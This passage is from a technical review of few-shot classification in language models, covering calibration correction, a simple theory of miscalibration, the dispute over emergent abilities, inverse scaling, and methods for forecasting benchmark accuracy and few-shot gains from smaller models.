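The correction also affects how much choosing good examples can help. Before it, the standard deviation of accuracy across the random sets of four examples averaged 9.4 points for the smaller model and 9.8 for the larger. Afterwards, these averages fell to 7.7 and 3.8. Some of the apparent benefit of good examples in a large model may therefore come from avoiding label bias, which the correction does without any selection of examples.

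Later methods improve somewhat on contextual calibration. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) compares it with prototypical calibration on BLOOM, an open model. With four examples, contextual calibration raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 71.7% to 75.9%, and prototypical calibration raised it to 78.5%. These accuracy scores don't show whether the corrected probabilities are better calibrated, as measured by ECE.

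### A theory of calibration in in-context classification

Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, derive mathematically where miscalibration can come from in a very simple model, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. The model learns from many prompts, each with its own hidden rule for assigning two labels, and then has to infer the rule in a new prompt. The labels are partly random, so the right output for a new input is a probability.

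In the limit of many input features, they find that the log-odds R that the model gives a new input behave like

R = a₁CG + noise

where G measures how clearly the hidden rule assigns the input to one label, C is a constant that depends on how random the labels are, and a₁ is the strength of the signal in the trained model. The noise has a variance of

a₂/(2α) + (a₂ − a₁²)C²

Here α is the number of examples in the prompt divided by the number of input features, and a₂ measures the overall size of the trained weights. The first term is the error from inferring the rule from few examples, and doubling the number of examples halves it. The second term comes from training on a limited number of prompts, and adding examples to the new prompt doesn't reduce it. If both the prompts and the training set are large enough, the noise disappears and R becomes the true log-odds.

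The theory also predicts extreme overconfidence when there are too few training prompts for the number of weights and no penalty on large weights. The model can then fit all the training labels perfectly, and training keeps increasing the weights, so the model's confidence grows without limit. When the labels are pure chance, this happens below about two training prompts per weight, and the threshold is higher when there is a real pattern to learn. The number of weights is tied to the number of input features, so the theory cannot isolate the effect of model size.

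This model also leaves out label bias. It gives an input whose features are all zero a probability of exactly 50%, so it would pass the "N/A" test with any set of examples. Because the signal and the noise both follow a normal distribution, multiplying the log-odds by one suitable number would remove nearly all of the calibration error. Zhang and colleagues found that a single temperature, which does the same thing, barely helped Llama 2. Label bias is one plausible reason, since a temperature changes how confident a model is but never which label it favours.

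## Predicting few-shot accuracy at larger sizes

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to predict its accuracy beforehand. They can forecast its loss quite reliably from smaller models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Accuracy is harder to forecast. Some recent methods come within a few percentage points on standard benchmarks, but accuracy on many tasks doesn't follow a simple curve as models grow, and hardly anyone has tried to forecast how much adding examples to the prompt will help.

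### Smooth loss and sudden accuracy

Within a family, the loss tends to fall along a power law:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

N is the parameter count, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α is −0.1, each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 21%. The curve is smooth because the loss averages over many tokens and reflects every small shift in probability. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the correct label first.

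Take one invented test item with two labels and four models of increasing size:

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Loss (−ln p) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Squared error, (1 − p)² | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probability rises least between the second and third models, but accuracy goes from 0 to 1 there. The loss and the squared error, which is the item's contribution to the Brier score, fall at every step. Over a whole test, accuracy rises gradually if the items' probabilities cross 0.5 at different model sizes, but jumps if most of them cross at about the same size.

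Long labels can also make accuracy jump. If a model has to generate five tokens and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole label right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, p⁵ rises from 8% to 33% to 77%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For few-shot tasks, this means accuracy stays at chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. They conclude that one cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

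One of their cases is WiC, a word-meaning task on which GPT-3 and Chinchilla both stayed at chance with one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's architecture was the cause and proposed trying a different one. But PaLM, which has a similar architecture, rose above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters, an improvement that extrapolating from GPT-3's flat results would have missed.

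The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families, as Wei, Tay and colleagues acknowledge. They list MMLU performance as emerging at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, 280 billion in Gopher and 70 billion in Chinchilla. Llama 3.1 now scores far above chance with 8 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers. They offer three kinds of evidence from language models:

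- More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two measures, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match with a target text.
- The sudden gains of LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared when they scored the same multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score.
- On arithmetic, small GPT-3 models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be above chance on a larger test.

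The 92% figure partly reflects how often BIG-bench tasks use those two measures. The LaMDA result is more direct, because only the scoring changed. However, a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has improved at the task. On a two-label task, a model that cannot tell the labels apart has a Brier score of 0.41 if it guesses at random with 90% confidence, and a better score of 0.25 if it always gives each label 50%.

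Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered the choice of measure. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They argued that this does not reveal the size at which accuracy will start to rise, and noted that sudden gains occur on classification tasks, where partial credit for a long answer is not an issue.

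The two sides therefore agree on much of the evidence. Accuracy can jump while the underlying probability changes smoothly, but the jump still matters to someone who needs correct labels. The practical question is whether the change in probability can be used to forecast the jump in accuracy.

Some sudden gains may also have causes other than scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous measures remove some jumps but not all. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. A sweep with one run per size could then show a jump that is due to chance.

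Wu and Lo (2024) propose in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that average performance can stay flat as models grow because two opposite trends cancel out. Performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises and then falls before improving steadily. Average performance climbs quickly once performance on easy questions starts to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate curves to forecast when this will happen.

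### The probabilities of wrong answers

A smooth rise in the probability of the correct answer is not enough to forecast accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question whose correct answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the full 0.6.

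One study used five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to measure how closely a model's score on each question followed its training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled so that the answer options summed to one. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

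With two labels, the loss on the correct label can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a small model classifying a review gives "Positive" a probability of 0.04 and "Negative" 0.06, with the rest on words that are not labels. A larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.30. If the review is positive, the loss on the correct label halves, from 3.2 to 1.6. But "Positive" still has only 40% of the probability given to the two labels, so both models wrongly choose "Negative". The larger model is better at predicting that a label should come next, but no better at choosing the correct one.

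These results also qualify some of the same researchers' earlier argument about the Brier score. The score can turn a jump into a smooth curve for a whole task without making individual answers easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one. These probabilities tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong answers can vary by several orders of magnitude.

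### Forecasting in two steps

Developers can avoid fitting accuracy directly to size or compute. They first forecast the loss on the correct answers from training compute, and then convert that loss into accuracy. Here is the procedure with invented numbers:

1. Small models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations have losses of 1.40, 1.25 and 1.10. The loss falls by 0.15 per tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for 10²⁵ operations is 0.65.
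2. Results from existing models show that the log-odds of a right answer are about 6 × (1.10 − loss). A loss of 0.65 gives log-odds of 2.7, or an accuracy of 94%.

Meta used this method to forecast the accuracy of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ARC-Challenge. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the first step used models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained with up to 10²² operations. The final model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many. For the second step, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the same small models and the older Llama 2 models. The team describes the forecast as only slightly too low but gives no figure for the error.

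This success is less impressive than the 3,800-fold gap suggests. The largest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the final model's compute, so the second step extrapolated over a much smaller range. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was also easier to predict because the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.1%, where an S-shaped curve is nearly flat. In the invented example, an error of 0.05 in the forecast loss changes accuracy by 2 points near 94% but by 7 points near 50%. The paper illustrates the method with only this benchmark, which is little evidence of how well it would work on a task where the large model gets half the answers wrong.

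More recent methods try to improve parts of this procedure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises one average loss and one fixed S-shaped curve as too rigid. It replaces them with a small neural network that takes the losses on individual tokens and the model's accuracy so far, and outputs a range for later accuracy. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) keeps a fixed formula but uses several losses, measured on different texts. It reports a close fit on 14 benchmarks, but a close fit to existing results is weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

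*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether a model's first 80,000 training steps can predict its accuracy after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. A measure based on expert solutions to the target task gave better forecasts than general loss or compute. However, this tests longer training at one model size, and a larger model may differ in other ways.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the clearest error figures. It gives models varying amounts of help with each question. Even models that score near zero without help improve smoothly as the help increases, so their results with help provide information that their unaided accuracy does not. The paper fits accuracy to both model scale and the amount of help, then forecasts the largest model's accuracy without help. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard curve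 fitted to scale alone.

### Pooling many model families

Most model families have only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this problem by combining results from 77 base models in 21 families. They found that one general factor explains nearly 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks, and three factors together explain about 97%.

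The method has two main parts. Within each family, a model's factors S rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. Across all families, the log-odds of success on a new task depend on S in the same way:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

log-odds of a right answer ≈ βS + α

C is the training compute. The values of θ and ν differ between families, while β and α depend only on the task. In an invented task with a single factor S, the log-odds of a correct answer are 2S − 3. Family A starts at S = 1 and gains 0.5 with every tenfold increase in compute, so its accuracy goes from 27% to 50% to 73%. Family B has S = 1.5 at the same starting compute, so its accuracy begins at 50%. The two families follow different curves when accuracy is plotted against compute, but the same curve when it is plotted against S.

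Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested the curves on 30 stronger models. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had classed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted the rise in accuracy, and did so much better when based on the factors than on training compute. The team had also published its formulas before the release of Llama 3.1 405B and several other models, whose results matched the forecasts well.

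However, the method calculates S from a model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. In these tests, it predicted an existing large model's performance on one task from its results on others. This helps someone choose between available models, even when their sizes are secret. A developer who wants a forecast before training must also extrapolate S from compute, which adds another source of error.

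Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise this approach for fitting too many separate coefficients, which they say leads to poor predictions. Their own model uses 285 language models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. It assumes four skills, which roughly correspond to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A family can start higher or lower on each skill, but size and training data have the same effect in every family. The expected accuracy on a benchmark is

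γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−η))

where η combines the skills that the benchmark requires and γ is the accuracy from guessing. On a four-option test, γ is 0.25, so a model with η = 0 should score 62.5%.

Common sense depended more on parameter count (coefficient 0.84) than on the amount of training text (0.38), while mathematics depended more on training text (0.77) than on parameter count (0.43). A forecast based on parameter count alone should therefore work better for some tasks than for others.

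This method also gives a 95% range for each forecast. Cai and colleagues tested it by predicting the scores of held-out models such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B, partly from smaller models in the same families. Nearly all the results fell within the ranges. Most of the ranges were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Scores on these two benchmarks do not rise cleanly with size. The width came mainly from variation between models that the skills do not explain, so fitting the same formula to more models would not narrow the ranges much.

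### Tasks without a predictable trend

Irregular results are common even when researchers forecast accuracy from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, accuracy fell, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy or rose suddenly.

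Accuracy on the same task could look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in the first study, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the second. On BoolQ, a trend appeared in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models, which had 20 million to one billion parameters, covered a narrower range of losses that was too small to show it.

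The BoolQ case suggests that 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts. Small models often score near chance, and no method can find a trend in their accuracy before one appears. A researcher who starts with 8-billion-parameter models may do better. Lourie and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that researchers should check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, likewise finds that better measures reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

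### Accuracy that falls and then recovers

On some tasks, larger models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected 11 datasets with this pattern through a public contest. They identify four likely causes:

- The model repeats a text it has memorised instead of following the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text.
- It solves an easier task that resembles the real one.
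- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

The last cause can affect few-shot classification. Suppose a model must judge whether bets were worth making, and in the prompt's examples every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The labels are correct, but they also fit the simpler rule that a bet was good if it won. A larger model may learn this rule more readily and then mislabel a good bet that lost.

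A downward trend may not last, either. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, accuracy recovered in sufficiently large models. Extrapolating the decline on those tasks would have given the wrong direction. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on all 11 tasks either followed a U-shape or stayed flat. The researchers wrote the examples by hand for each task, so the result does not show that randomly drawn examples would help as much.

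In newer families, larger models also do worse than smaller ones on some individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 such questions in tests of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. Their share ranged from 3.9% of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 11.3% of the questions in BoolQ. Some would appear by chance, because when many models answer many questions, the smaller models will do better on a few, and selecting those questions guarantees a large apparent effect. Results on new questions of the same kind would be better evidence.

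### Forecasting the gain from examples

None of these methods directly forecasts the few-shot gain in classification, and none forecasts the selection gain at all. Ruan and colleagues came closest by forecasting how much written reasoning helps on mathematics problems. They fitted one curve to weaker models' accuracy with ordinary few-shot prompts and another to their accuracy with worked solutions, then took the difference. Both curves predicted the results of stronger models fairly well. The same procedure would work for prompts with and without examples, or with chosen and random examples.

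*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a joint function of training compute and prompt length. The researchers fitted this function to 12 Llama 2 models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. The first few examples helped most, and later ones added little. In principle, the function could predict the benefit of adding examples at a given level of compute. But it treats examples only as additional length, so it cannot account for their quality.

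A gain is harder to forecast or measure than a single accuracy because it is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own error. If one forecast is too high and the other too low, the errors add up. With two independent forecasts, each typically off by 4.3 points (the best figure above), the gain would typically be off by about 6 points, which is more than most of the selection gains in the studies of large models.

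The GPT-3 results show how this can happen. The forecasts below come from straight lines fitted to the scores of the four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size:

| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, few-shot accuracy | 77 | 77.5 |
| BoolQ, zero-shot accuracy | 70 | 60.5 |
| **BoolQ, few-shot gain** | 7 | 17.0 |
| RTE, few-shot accuracy | 64 | 72.9 |
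| RTE, zero-shot accuracy | 69 | 63.5 |
| **RTE, few-shot gain** | −5 | 9.4 |

On BoolQ, the forecast few-shot accuracy was almost exactly right, but the forecast gain from adding examples was 10 points too low because the largest model did worse than expected without them. On RTE, few-shot accuracy was higher than forecast and zero-shot accuracy was lower, so the forecast gain was 14 points too low. A straight line is a crude method and four models are a small sample, but a better forecast of few-shot accuracy alone would not have corrected the error in the BoolQ gain.
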